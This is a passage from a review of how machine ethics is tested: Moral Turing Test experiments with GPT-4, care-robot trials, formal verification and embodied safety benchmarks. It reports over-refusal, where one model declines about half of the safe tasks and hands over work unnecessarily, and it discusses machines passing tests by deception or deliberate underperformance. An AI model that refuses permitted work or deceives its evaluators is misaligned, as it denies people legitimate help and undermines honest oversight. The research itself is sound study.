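Such a total can hide a single terrible act. In one of the other six pairs, the robot might have crushed a tablet into a patient's porridge after she refused it. Allen and colleagues considered a stricter rule, under which the machine must not come out worse than the human in any pair. They thought even this might be too lenient, because people often behave badly and we may want machines to do better.

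Other researchers have used Turing's name for tests of different things. Robert Sparrow's *The Turing triage test* concerns whether a machine is a moral patient. Sparrow proposes that a machine has moral standing comparable to a person's if we could replace one of two people who need saving with the machine and still face the same kind of dilemma. In *Ascribing Moral Value and the Embodied Turing Test*, people watched a robot dog and tried to tell whether a human was controlling it.

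### Agreement with ethicists

Susan and Michael Anderson, who programmed Nao to remind patients about their medicine, used another variant to test GenEth, a program that derives ethical principles from cases that an ethicist has judged. In what they call an Ethical Turing Test, ethicists choose the best action in a series of dilemmas. The program's score is how often its choice matches theirs, so nobody has to guess which answers came from the machine.

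The Andersons gave 28 multiple-choice questions to five ethicists, whose answers matched those of the Andersons' program, GenEth, 123 times out of 140 (88%). That figure is slightly inflated because one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed with it 85% of the time. Most of the questions also came from cases that the Andersons had used to train the program, so the test is weaker evidence of how it would handle new ones.

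This variant improves on the original by comparing the machine with experts instead of average people, and a rising score shows that the machine is improving. But it needs a correct answer to each question, a requirement Allen and colleagues had hoped to avoid. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes the same difficulty in MedEthEx, an earlier system from the Andersons that gave advice on medical ethics. MedEthEx could not learn from two trainers who disagreed, so at best it approximated the views of the one ethicist who trained it.

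A machine can also match people's answers without understanding the subject. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) compares this with mathematics. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would repeat their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller. Likewise, a machine that perfectly predicted ethicists' answers would have good moral performance, at least by the ethicists' standards, but might have no moral competence. GenEth has an advantage over most machines here because it produces a principle that people can read and criticise.

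### Testing GPT-4

Philosophers discussed the Moral Turing Test for more than twenty years without anyone running it properly. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) believed their study, *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, was the first systematic attempt. They recruited a representative sample of US adults, of whom 299 finished the survey, and analysed the answers of the 286 who passed checks on attention and comprehension.

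Participants read ten pairs of short passages, each explaining why some act was or wasn't wrong. Five of the acts were moral violations, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and five only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. A student wrote one passage in each pair and GPT-4 wrote the other. The students' passages were the best from an introductory philosophy class of 68 undergraduates. The researchers used GPT-4's first answer each time and did not tell the model to sound human.

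In the first half of the experiment, participants did not know a machine had written any of the passages. For each pair, they said which passage or writer was better on each of ten measures, or that they had no preference. Afterwards they guessed who the writers were, and only seven people suggested an AI. The table shows GPT-4's average lead, which is the number of pairs in which a participant preferred GPT-4 minus the number in which they preferred the student. A lead of 10 would mean they preferred GPT-4 in every pair.

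| Judgement | GPT-4's average lead |
|---|---|
| More intelligent | 2.96 |
| More rational | 2.40 |
| Agreed with more | 2.10 |
| More trustworthy | 1.54 |
| More virtuous | 1.17 |
| Fairer | 1.12 |
| A better person | 1.08 |
| More compassionate | 0.10 |

Every lead in the table except the one for compassion was statistically significant, and Aharoni and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 passed the comparative form of the test. They describe the overall effect as large. It is large in the sense that most participants favoured GPT-4, but they favoured it only slightly. On virtue, the average participant preferred GPT-4 in only about one more pair than they preferred the student.

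In the second half, the researchers revealed that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair and asked participants to identify it. Participants were right about 71% of the time on average, from 58% for the hardest pair to 82% for the easiest. Four-fifths of them were right in more than half of the pairs. GPT-4 therefore failed the original form of the test. The researchers had predicted that people would do no better than chance.

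Allen and colleagues had worried about this combination of results, but it isn't clear that participants identified GPT-4 by its better answers. When they chose from a list of differences between the passages, 70% picked word choice and 70% picked length. GPT-4's passages were about a quarter longer. Participants gave these explanations afterwards, so they may not be the real reasons either. Calling 71% a failure is a little harsh, since it is close to the figure Turing predicted for his own game, though his judges, unlike these participants, could ask questions.

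The students are also a weak standard of comparison, because most people who want moral advice would hope for something better than a paragraph by even a good first-year philosophy student.

### Comparisons with professional advisers

In *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023) took 50 questions from ten advice columns and showed each of 404 participants one question with two replies, the columnist's and ChatGPT's. Participants rated ChatGPT's reply as more balanced, complete and empathetic.

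Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o against a harder opponent, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 of the column's dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance. GPT-4o may have had an unfair advantage, because some of the columns were published before its training cutoff.

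Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, point out this problem and avoid it by using 20 dilemmas that the column published after GPT-4's release. They also gave GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to copy, so that style would matter less. In a pilot study, laypeople who didn't know the source found GPT-4's advice more useful than Appiah's in 59.6% of comparisons. MBA students preferred it in 51.3%, and a small panel of academics and clergy in 55.5%. Only the laypeople's preference was statistically significant. The expert panel was too small to show that experts rate the two equally, but the results give no sign that experts find GPT-4's advice worse than Appiah's.

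The main experiment tested how much knowing the source of advice affects people's preferences. One group of participants read only the dilemmas and chose an AI over a human expert as their preferred adviser 27.4% of the time. A second group read both pieces of advice, labelled by source, and chose the AI's as more useful 46.8% of the time. A third group read the advice without labels and chose the AI's 53.7% of the time.

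The rise from 27.4% to 46.8% may be partly due to the change of question, as Meincke and colleagues acknowledge, because choosing an adviser is different from saying which advice is more useful. The second and third groups are easier to compare. Participants who saw the labels preferred the AI's advice about seven percentage points less often than those who didn't, although the advice was the same. People's general reluctance to let machines make moral decisions, which Bigman and Gray had found, therefore seems to weaken but not disappear once they read a machine's advice.

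In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) found a similar prejudice. They collected answers to 60 scenarios from people and from two versions of GPT-3.5, an older model than GPT-4. New participants then guessed who had written each answer, earning a small bonus for each correct guess, and said whether they agreed with it. They guessed correctly 64% of the time with the older version and 71% with the newer one.

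In the most distressing dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley, participants agreed with the machines' answers more than with the humans'. Yet they generally agreed less with answers they believed came from a machine, whatever their actual source. Some participants must have agreed with a machine's answer while believing that a human wrote it.

All these results could depend on style more than on moral quality. A published reply to Aharoni and colleagues takes this position in its title, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025). Garcia and colleagues tested a similar idea by having GPT-3.5 shorten the older model's answers and add typing errors. Participants then no longer preferred the machine in the distressing dilemmas, which supports the stylistic explanation. But neither the length of an answer nor its typing errors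 predicted whether people agreed with it. They were more likely to disagree with answers that used words like "save" and "deaths", which suggests that they were also reacting to the argument. Style probably explains some of the results, but nobody has yet shown how much.

Even if style were removed, ratings would show only what people think of the advice. Maier, who has studied biases in language models' moral judgements, told PsyPost that favourable ratings don't mean the advice is "actually more sound". A patient may mistakenly think the robot's advice is thoughtful, as she may with a doctor's.

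### Objections to the test

In 2016, eight years before the GPT-4 experiment, Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, argued that no version of the test was good enough for evaluating autonomous systems. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine passes by making the same impression on judges as a human would, or a better one.
2. A machine can make that impression by deceiving the judges, by reasoning badly but arriving at acceptable answers, or while behaving worse than it is capable of.
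3. An adequate evaluation of a machine that makes decisions about people would detect all of these.
4. Therefore, the test is not an adequate evaluation.

The first premise also holds for the comparative form, because judges still see only what the machine says or a description of what it did.

There is now some evidence for the second premise's claim about deception. After Garcia and colleagues had the machine's answers shortened and misspelt, participants identified the source less than 60% of the time. These changes brought the machine closer to passing the original test without improving its moral reasoning. In the GPT-4 experiment, nobody asked the model to pass itself off as human, so a model trying to do so might have been much harder to identify.

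Bad reasoning is harder to catch. Suppose the care robot has learned to call the nurse whenever a patient uses the word "dizzy". It will do the right thing for a patient whose heart tablets make her dizzy, and judges who read the record will approve. It will also call the nurse when she says she is dizzy with happiness. Judges will find the mistake only if the test includes a case like that.

The robot could also pass the test while behaving worse than it should. If it can look up the side effects of every drug in a second and a typical carer can't, it should behave better than the carer.

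The third premise seems right for care robots, although a less demanding evaluation might be enough for a machine that recommends birthday presents. A defender of the test might object that driving examiners pass learners after a half-hour drive without inspecting their reasoning. But an examiner can assume that the learner is much like earlier learners, and that someone who stops for a pedestrian in a red coat will stop for one in a blue coat, whereas nobody can safely assume this about a new kind of machine.

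Arnold and Scheutz propose verification instead. Designers would build the system to be transparent and to represent explicitly the norms it bases its decisions on, so that people could check its reasoning before relying on its behaviour. For the care robot, an engineer might look for the norm "never give medicine secretly" and check that no plan the robot can adopt would break it.

Verification suits a robot like the Andersons', which calculates how far each action satisfies its duties. It is much harder with a language model, which contains no list of norms to inspect. A hospital could partly address this problem by putting a simple program between the language model and the robot's arm to block any plan that involves hiding a tablet. The engineer could verify that program, but not the language model's reasons for its plan.

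Verification also doesn't show that the norms are good. An engineer could prove that the robot always waits exactly an hour before calling the nurse, but an hour might be too long. Judges who compared the robot's records with a good nurse's might notice this even if the engineer had not. It seems best to use both methods, since each can find mistakes the other would miss.

Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, argue that morality is mainly about actions and that it doesn't matter how well someone talks about them. They conclude that the Moral Turing Test is badly designed for evaluating morality in AI systems because its different versions focus on conversation.

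Their first premise is mostly right. A ward manager who lectures on consent and then hides tablets in patients' food is a hypocrite, and her lectures don't count in her favour. But talking is sometimes the morally important act. If a patient asks the robot whether she can safely skip a dose, its answer may matter more than anything it does physically.

The claim about conversation is accurate for the experiments researchers have run, all of which used written answers. It is less accurate for the version proposed by Allen and colleagues, who had seen the problem and suggested comparing actions instead. Judges in that version would still read descriptions of the actions, and whoever wrote them would have decided what to include. Researchers can avoid this by watching the robot act, in physical trials or simulations. GPT-4's paragraph on why armed robbery is wrong is no evidence of how a robot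 controlled by GPT-4 would treat a patient.

### Two defences

Linda Johansson defends the Moral Turing Test in *The Functional Morality of Robots* (2010) with an argument much like Mark Coeckelbergh's. We judge people by what they do and the reasons they give, without checking whether they really understand or are only using words correctly, so she thinks we should judge robots the same way. She concludes that we should hold a robot that passes the test morally responsible for what it does.

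One of her examples involves aliens who turn out to be robots. In a version set in a hospital, a nurse has worked on the ward for twenty years, sat with dying patients and owned up to her mistakes, and an X-ray then shows that she is a machine. It would be strange to decide on the spot that she had never been responsible for anything. (Whether the evidence about robots really is the same as the evidence about people is part of the wider dispute over imitation.)

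The example is persuasive because the nurse's colleagues have seen her act over twenty years, including when she was tired, when nobody was checking, and when doing the right thing was inconvenient. By contrast, the participants in Aharoni and colleagues' experiment saw ten paragraphs. Someone could accept everything Johansson says about the nurse and still think that no existing test provides enough evidence to hold a robot responsible.

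Bohn (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, makes the more limited claim that passing is sufficient for acting morally but not necessary. A kind but inarticulate carer might do badly in a conversation about ethics, and so could a machine that acts morally. On Bohn's view, GPT-4's failure in the second half of the experiment doesn't show that it can't act morally, especially if participants recognised it by the length of its sentences. In a 2024 paper, Diane Proudfoot discussed how the test relates to Turing's own, and Bohn replied with *In Defense of the Moral Turing Test* (2025).

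Treating the test as sufficient removes the objection about machines that are too good to pass. But it makes the test's difficulty much more important, because nothing that can't act morally should be able to pass. A short written test clearly doesn't meet that standard, since a student could copy good answers from a textbook without caring about any of them. A test lasting months, with unfamiliar cases, follow-up questions and real temptations to cut corners, would come much closer.

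### What a pass shows

If the functional account is right, a machine that passed such a long and varied test would be a moral agent, or something very close to one. GPT-4's result wouldn't qualify it, because the result shows only that the model can explain why ten fairly obvious acts are or aren't wrong, which is a small part of what a moral agent does.

On the standard account, even the long test could show only good moral performance. Véliz would say a machine without feelings might pass and still not act for moral reasons. On Semler's view, a pass could count for more, because a judge can ask questions that test the abilities she considers enough for moral understanding. But that requires a conversation, which the experiments with GPT-4 and its successors didn't include. Semler would also want evidence that the machine had beliefs and desires of its own, which good answers alone don't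 provide.

People on both sides of the debate over robot moral agency can learn more from a failure than from a pass in the comparative form of the test. If judges who don't know which records are the robot's consistently find that it treated patients worse than the carers did, the hospital has a good reason not to use it, whether or not the robot is a moral agent. If the robot passes, the hospital still has to find out what it does when a patient says something that wasn't in the test.

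## Testing what robots do in physical trials and simulations

Researchers have to watch what a care robot does when someone could come to harm, because its written record may not show whether it would notice a patient walking towards a wet floor or reach her in time. They can't endanger real people, so they use other robots as stand-ins or simulate the whole situation.

### A robot that predicts harm

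In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) used small mobile robots called e-pucks to test Winfield's consequence engine, which lets a robot internally simulate what each action would lead to. One robot, the rescuer, had the engine. Another stood in for a human and drove straight towards a hole it couldn't detect, a 60 cm square that existed only in the software.

The engine repeated these steps every half-second:

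1. Take the position and heading of both robots from an overhead tracking system.
2. Simulate up to about 30 actions that the rescuer could take next, looking ten seconds ahead.
3. Score how dangerous each action would be for the rescuer and for the human.
4. If the human is equally safe whatever the rescuer does, choose an action that is safe for the rescuer. Otherwise, choose the action that is least dangerous for the human.

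Winfield and colleagues illustrate the scoring with four actions. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means falling into the hole.

| Rescuer's action | Danger to rescuer | Danger to human |
|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |
| Go ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Go straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Go ahead and right | 4 | 4 |

The rescuer goes right and risks a collision, although it could have kept itself safe. Winfield and colleagues compare this behaviour to the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction. They don't claim that an ethicist would call the robot ethical.

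On its own, the rescuer avoided the hole every time. With one stand-in, it succeeded every time by driving into the other robot's path, which made that robot swerve to avoid a collision. The researchers then added a second stand-in, heading for the hole at the same time. Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014), Winfield's own account, reports that the rescuer saved one robot in 16 of 33 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14.

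The rescuer had enough time to save one robot even in the runs where it saved neither. Videos showed that it sometimes set off towards one, detected the danger to the other and changed direction, until it was too late to save either. The engine started afresh every half-second and did not commit the rescuer to finishing a rescue it had begun. Small differences in when and where the robots started often broke the tie between them, so some of the successes were partly due to luck.

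Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for choosing which of the two to save, but they thought ethicists, not engineers, should decide on it. That is reasonable if the choice is between a child and an adult, but it is a less convincing reason to let the robot dither. Saving one person is better than saving nobody under almost any ethical theory, and choosing at random would have achieved that.

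The trials also made prediction easy because the rescuer's model of the arena was programmed in advance, and the stand-ins drove in nearly straight lines and reliably swerved. A real patient might instead stop, speed up, or trip over the rescuer. Winfield's earlier essay for Robohub describes such a robot as able to attend to one kind of moral consideration, which is much less than being able to choose the right action all things considered.

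### Changing one line of code

A robot that can predict harm can also use its predictions to cause harm. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018) demonstrated this with two Nao robots. One played a human who had to choose between two buttons without knowing which was correct. The other played an assistant who knew the answer. The assistant could do nothing, or it could walk to or point at either button. It predicted the player's choice from the direction she was moving in, and assumed she would go wherever it pointed.

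Vanderelst and Winfield had the assistant score each predicted outcome for the player with the formula

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

where d is her final distance from the wrong button, in metres. If she ends up on the wrong button, q is about 0.08, and if she ends up a metre away from it, q is almost 1. The assistant calculated the same score for itself. The researchers then changed a single line of code, which determined the score that the assistant tried to maximise.

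| Assistant | What it maximises | Player heads for the correct button | Player heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | Her score | Does nothing | Points to the correct button |
| Competitive | Its own score | Takes the correct button and blocks her | Takes the correct button |
| Aggressive | Minus her score | Points to the wrong button | Does nothing |

Vanderelst and Winfield admit that this result is hardly surprising, but they take the danger seriously. A dishonest manufacturer could design robots to exploit customers in subtle ways, a user could choose bad settings, or a hacker could alter the ethical rules of a whole fleet of driverless cars. They still advocated ethical robots in a 2016 version of the paper, but by 2018 they had serious doubts about giving explicit ethical rules to any robot whose mistakes could endanger people.

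Leaving out the rules also has a drawback, because a care robot needs to predict a fall to prevent it. The experiment matters more for how people test robots. The aggressive assistant predicted the player's losses exactly as well as the ethical one did, so both would score the same on a test of whether they could recognise danger.

### What formal verification proves

Thirty-three runs can't cover everything a robot might do. Formal verification is a mathematical check that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. In its most popular form, model checking, a program works through every possible course of events in a model of the system and checks whether the requirement always holds.

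In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), Dennis, Fisher and Winfield rewrote the consequence engine so that they could check it this way. They replaced the arena with a 25-square grid that had a hole in the middle. At each step, the robot could move to any square, and each of two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

They proved that the robot always reached its destination. They couldn't prove that nobody fell into the hole, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the second human. They did prove that if the robot believed a human was in danger and that it had a safe path to that human, it would never come to believe that the human had fallen in. The first human never fell, but the second fell with a probability of about 72%.

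Dennis and colleagues also tested the engine without the grid. They gave it four unnamed actions, each of which could have any combination of four bad outcomes: the human falls, the robot falls, the human collides with something, or the robot does. That gives 16 possibilities for each action and 16⁴ = 65,536 combinations altogether. In all of them, the engine never chose an action that it predicted would put the human in the hole unless every other action would too.

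This proves that the engine has the priorities its designers intended, but not that its predictions are correct. If a care robot wrongly predicts that a dizzy patient will stay in her chair, it may follow its priorities by leaving to fetch her tea, and she may still fall. The engine also looks only one action ahead, so it could choose a harmless action that leaves it with only bad options.

The proof doesn't strictly apply to the e-pucks either. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), which compares several such systems, explains that the original robots added up weighted scores, and that the researchers converted these into logical rules about who suffered what so that they could verify the robots.

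Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, proved that a program with a given ethical policy always picks the most ethical plan available, to the best of its beliefs. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, put a verified ethical layer on physical robots and added a recorder, like an aircraft's black box, so that people could inspect the layer's decisions afterwards. They used Asimov's laws because the laws are familiar, without endorsing them as a good moral code.

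Bremner and colleagues accept that nobody can prove a robot will always do the right thing in an unpredictable world, but they say we can still prove that it acts for the right reasons. They use "reasons" to mean the beliefs and rules in its program, which Véliz would not count as moral reasons.

Engineers have continued to verify narrow systems. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes a method that classifies a drone's possible actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and checks its behaviour against those categories. Verifying a whole complex robot is probably unrealistic, according to *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), partly because some components don't work with explicit symbols and partly because there are too many possibilities to check. Both of these obstacles to verification also apply to language models.

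### Written constitutions for robots

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried giving such models rules in ordinary language. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the ASIMOV benchmark, a collection of undesirable situations generated from hospital injury reports and images of real scenes. The researchers ask a model whether an action is desirable and compare its answers with people's.

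The researchers also had AI models write constitutions, which are lists of rules for a robot to consult before it acts. An automatic process then amended the rules to make them more nuanced. For example, a rule against handling sharp objects might gain an exception for chopping vegetables when nobody is within reach. With the best generated constitution, a model's answers matched people's 84.3% of the time, more often than with human-written rules or no rules.

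A constitution is easy to read, but it doesn't provide the kind of guarantee that Dennis and colleagues offered, because the model still has to interpret phrases such as "within reach" and nobody can prove that it will do so sensibly in every kitchen. The benchmark also measures agreement with people, whose judgement may be wrong, and the test of the Andersons' GenEth program has the same limitation.

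*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents a second version of the benchmark that focuses more directly on hazards. It includes generated videos in which a safe situation becomes unsafe, and tests whether models recognise the risk and when they would step in. It also tests whether models respect a robot's physical limits, such as how much it can lift.

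### Plans that work but cause harm

A model that can identify knives as dangerous may still leave one near a child. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with DESPITE, a benchmark of 12,279 tasks. In one task, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is near the table. It can leave the knife on the table or shut it in a drawer. The model receives a formal description of the scene, which includes the child but not the fact that the child's presence makes the table a dangerous place for a knife.

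Each task has a hidden danger counter that starts at zero and rises if the robot does something dangerous, such as putting a knife on the table while a child is near. A program works through the model's plan and counts it as safe only if it achieves the goal and leaves the counter at zero. The same plan therefore always gets the same verdict, though people and an AI model had to decide beforehand what counted as dangerous.

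An unworkable plan can't be safe on this definition, so Zhang and colleagues also measured how often a plan avoided danger whether or not it would work. They call this "safety intention", although it measures what is in the plan and not what the model intends. The share of safe plans turned out to be very close to a simple product:

safe plans ≈ workable plans × plans that avoid danger

The table gives results for some of the 23 models.

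| Model | Workable plans | Plans that avoid danger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5% | 41.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 52.5% | 52.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 90% | 50.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Exp Thinking | 99.3% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99.6% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 99.5% | 81.4% |

The larger Llama model has over 100 times as many parameters as the smaller one. By the formula, its share of safe plans should be about 27% (0.525 × 0.520), compared with about 0.2% for the smaller model. If it were better only at planning and not at avoiding danger, the share would still be about 22% (0.525 × 0.414). Most of the apparent gain in safety therefore comes from making plans that work.

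These percentages don't show how often a household robot would hurt someone, because the researchers selected the 1,044 tasks that were difficult for seven models. They also tested the proprietary models in November 2025, and companies have since released stronger ones. The comparison between planning and avoiding danger is more informative than the absolute numbers.

The benchmark also includes what Zhang and colleagues call normative dangers, such as invading someone's privacy or delivering a parcel in the middle of a church service. Tasks with these dangers made up 18.4% of the tasks that models found easiest to complete safely and 40.0% of the hardest, although they needed shorter plans than tasks with physical dangers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a robot can detect a spill or a burn with sensors, but has to infer consent or bad timing from context. For example, a care robot might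 reliably check the temperature of a patient's bath but fail to close the bathroom door for privacy.

### Knowing when to stop or ask for help

A robot that refused every task would avoid harm but be useless. In *EmbodiSafety*, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models could choose a suitable response. The benchmark has 1,092 tasks with a single image and 540 with a sequence of images. A model can go ahead, refuse, ask a question, or go ahead with precautions. In the tasks with a sequence, it can also recover from a failure by itself or hand over to a person.

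The model first has to choose the right type of response. Unless the task is safe to carry out as it stands, the model then has to identify the danger or the missing information. Finally, it has to propose a suitable next step. Another model, GPT-5, graded the last two parts and agreed with human experts on about 93% of a sample. The first three columns of results below are for single images, and each counts only answers that also passed the earlier checks.

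| Model | Right response | Right danger too | Fully correct | Fully correct, sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72.6% | 69.6% | 56.1% | 61.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 70.6% | 67.7% | 55.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72.6% | 68.8% | 51.5% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 53.4% | 41.8% | 24.1% | 26.9% |
| RoboBrain2.0-7B | 37.6% | 31.9% | 19.6% | 9.6% |

The best models rarely agreed to harmful requests. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, but it also failed to simply go ahead with 49.2% of the safe single-image tasks. RoboBrain2.0-7B, a model built for robots, went ahead with 83.5% of the harmful requests in the sequences.

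In a care home, it matters both when a robot calls a person unnecessarily and when it tries to recover by itself but needs a person. If the robot calls the nurse whenever it drops a spoon, she may start to ignore its calls. Claude Opus 5.5 handed over to a person in 22.2% of the cases where the robot could have recovered by itself. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B tried to recover in 84.9% of the cases that needed a person.

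After Cui and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 40,000 safety examples, its fully correct answers on sequences rose from 13.1% to 27.4%. But it also handed over 55.6% of the failures it could have dealt with, up from 7.1%.

The scores are also an imperfect measure of whether a model sees danger. GPT-5.6 Sol got 50.3% of the single-image tasks fully right, and 32.3% when the researchers removed the images, so it must have worked out many answers from the wording alone. A robot can't rely on wording when, for example, a patient asks for her slippers without mentioning that the floor is wet.

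### Discrimination and unlawful orders

In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Hundt, Azeem and colleagues (2025) asked language models to make judgements that a robot might act on, and varied the description of the person concerned. The models labelled people described as "gypsy" or "mute" untrustworthy, but not people described as "European" or "able-bodied". When given free-form instructions, the models also accepted dangerous, violent or unlawful ones, including instructions to take away people's mobility aids.

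These were answers from models, not the actions of physical robots, and the models are now old. In EmbodiSafety, the best models accepted harmful requests at low rates, which suggests that developers have made progress on blatantly harmful orders. Those rates are little evidence about discrimination, because a robot can discriminate without doing anything that would look dangerous in a single task. If it waits ten minutes before calling the nurse for one patient and an hour for another, each decision may be defensible on its own. Someone can detect the unfairness only by comparing patients who differ in nothing relevant, as Hundt and colleagues did.

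### Failures of perception, planning and judgement

Suppose a dizzy patient starts to get up from her chair. The care robot might not notice that she is unsteady, which is a failure of perception. It might notice, but go to fetch her walking frame from the next room and come back too late, which is bad planning. Or it might see that she could fall, know how to prevent it, and strap her into the chair against her will, which is bad moral judgement.

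Winfield's rescuer saw both stand-ins but failed because it planned badly. The aggressive assistant saw and planned well but had a bad goal. It is often harder to tell what went wrong with a language model. When a model leaves the knife on the table, the DESPITE score doesn't show whether it overlooked the danger to the child or gave that danger too little weight.

EmbodiSafety separates the failures better. Of every 100 sequences in which GPT-6 Astra should have gone ahead with precautions, it chose the wrong type of response in about 30, misidentified the danger in 4, and proposed an inadequate way to handle it in 18. It got the remaining 48 fully right. The 18 are fairly clearly planning failures, but the 30 are ambiguous because the model may have either missed the danger or misjudged what response it required.

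Researchers could reduce this ambiguity by rerunning each failed task with more help. They could first state the danger, for example by telling the model that the child can reach the table. If the model then uses the drawer, it had probably overlooked the danger. If it doesn't, they could list the workable plans and their consequences and let it choose. A model that still leaves the knife within the child's reach has shown bad judgement.

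Most of these benchmarks mainly measure hazard recognition and planning. Moral agents need both skills, but so do people who plan to do harm. The tasks that involve consent, privacy or harmful requests come closer to testing morality, as do Hundt and colleagues' comparisons between people. Even on these, a good score shows moral performance, not moral competence. Formal verification can show that a robot's rules determine its choices, which is closer to showing competence, but it only works for programs simple enough to verify.

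A safety score can also reflect a hidden moral decision by whoever wrote the test. If the test counts a missed heart tablet as a danger but not deceiving the patient, a robot that hides the tablet in her porridge will pass, and one that respects her refusal to take it will fail.

### From simulation to a home

Results can differ considerably between a simulation and a physical trial. The second human on Dennis and colleagues' grid fell into the hole about 72% of the time, largely because the robot always began by moving to a far corner. This pattern did not appear in Winfield's arena, where the robots moved continuously and small differences in timing often decided who was saved. Winfield's rescue robot coped with errors in its predictions by updating them every half-second. A language model that writes a whole plan in advance may be unable to make such corrections.

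Zhang and colleagues think their tests underestimate how often real robots would fail, since a model that can't plan safely from a complete, unambiguous description is unlikely to do better from camera images. Homes are also full of irrelevant objects and options. When the researchers added irrelevant actions to 50 tasks, the share of plans that avoided danger fell by 10.9 percentage points on average. But a real robot can have safeguards that the tests leave out, such as a sensor that stops its arm when someone comes close, and the hardest tasks in a benchmark may be rare in a home.

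Cui and colleagues used generated images because many of the dangers would be unsafe to stage, and they plan to test simulated and real robots next. In their current tests, the robot never has to deal with the results of its own actions. A real care robot that spilled water at breakfast would still be there when the patient got up, and if it responded badly to the spill, it could create a new danger.

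Rare mistakes also add up. Suppose a robot makes a dangerous plan in only 1% of its morning visits, and that each visit is independent of the others. The chance of at least one dangerous plan in a year is

1 − 0.99³⁶⁵ ≈ 97%

A robot like this would get through a hundred simulated visits without a mistake more than a third of the time, so that result wouldn't rule out that the hospital had such a robot. The hospital would need far more simulated visits, then physical trials with actors, and then a long period in which a nurse could step in.

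## Testing the moral reasoning of language models

A hospital can't stage every conversation a care robot might have with a patient, so it also has reason to test the language model that controls the robot. A model can answer thousands of written questions in an afternoon, and nobody gets hurt if it answers badly. Google DeepMind, for example, built its robot planner on a general model. If such a model reasons badly about consent or privacy, the robot's plans and its explanations to nurses may go wrong in the same way.

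A language model that does well on written moral tests may not behave as well in a robot. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, warn that a model's analysis of cases in text doesn't show how it would behave in practice. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, mention EgoNormia, a test based on first-person video, in which models understood social norms far less well than people did. A care robot might be able to explain why it should knock before entering a bathroom, but fail to recognise the bathroom door in front of it.

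### Performance and competence

A care robot that leaves a dizzy patient alone after she refuses her tablet shows good moral performance, but it shows moral competence only if it did so because of her refusal and her reason for it, rather than because of something unrelated, such as a low battery.

In February 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities argued in the journal Nature that existing tests measure only performance. They called the main difficulty the facsimile problem. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) explains it as the risk that a model imitates the surface form of moral reasoning but has no stable commitments. Favourable ratings from human judges, like those GPT-4 received, can't rule this out.

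Testing is difficult partly because models have already been trained on the tests. UAB Reporter (2026), a publication of the university where one of the paper's authors works, explains that the training data includes the moral questions experts have devised for humans, along with commentary on the answers. Haas and colleagues therefore want adversarial tests, with unfamiliar questions that expose a model that merely guesses what people want to hear. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. The training data probably includes a lot about incest but nothing about this family, so a model can't simply repeat a familiar verdict.

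Another kind of test varies the details of a case. Haas and colleagues use the term "moral multidimensionality" for how ethics depends on context. Lying to one's spouse, for example, is usually wrong but usually acceptable if it protects a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. A tester could change both relevant and irrelevant details in the same question and see which ones affect the answer. A care robot's answer should change if the patient refuses her tablet because she has already taken it, but not if she is wearing a blue cardigan.

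Haas and colleagues also discuss pluralism, meaning that moral norms vary between cultures and fields of work. They suggest that testing for it may require a global effort to develop culturally specific evaluations. Pluralism makes inconsistency harder to interpret. If a robot tells one patient's family about her diagnosis but doesn't tell another patient's family about his, it may be respecting each family's customs, or it may have no settled policy.

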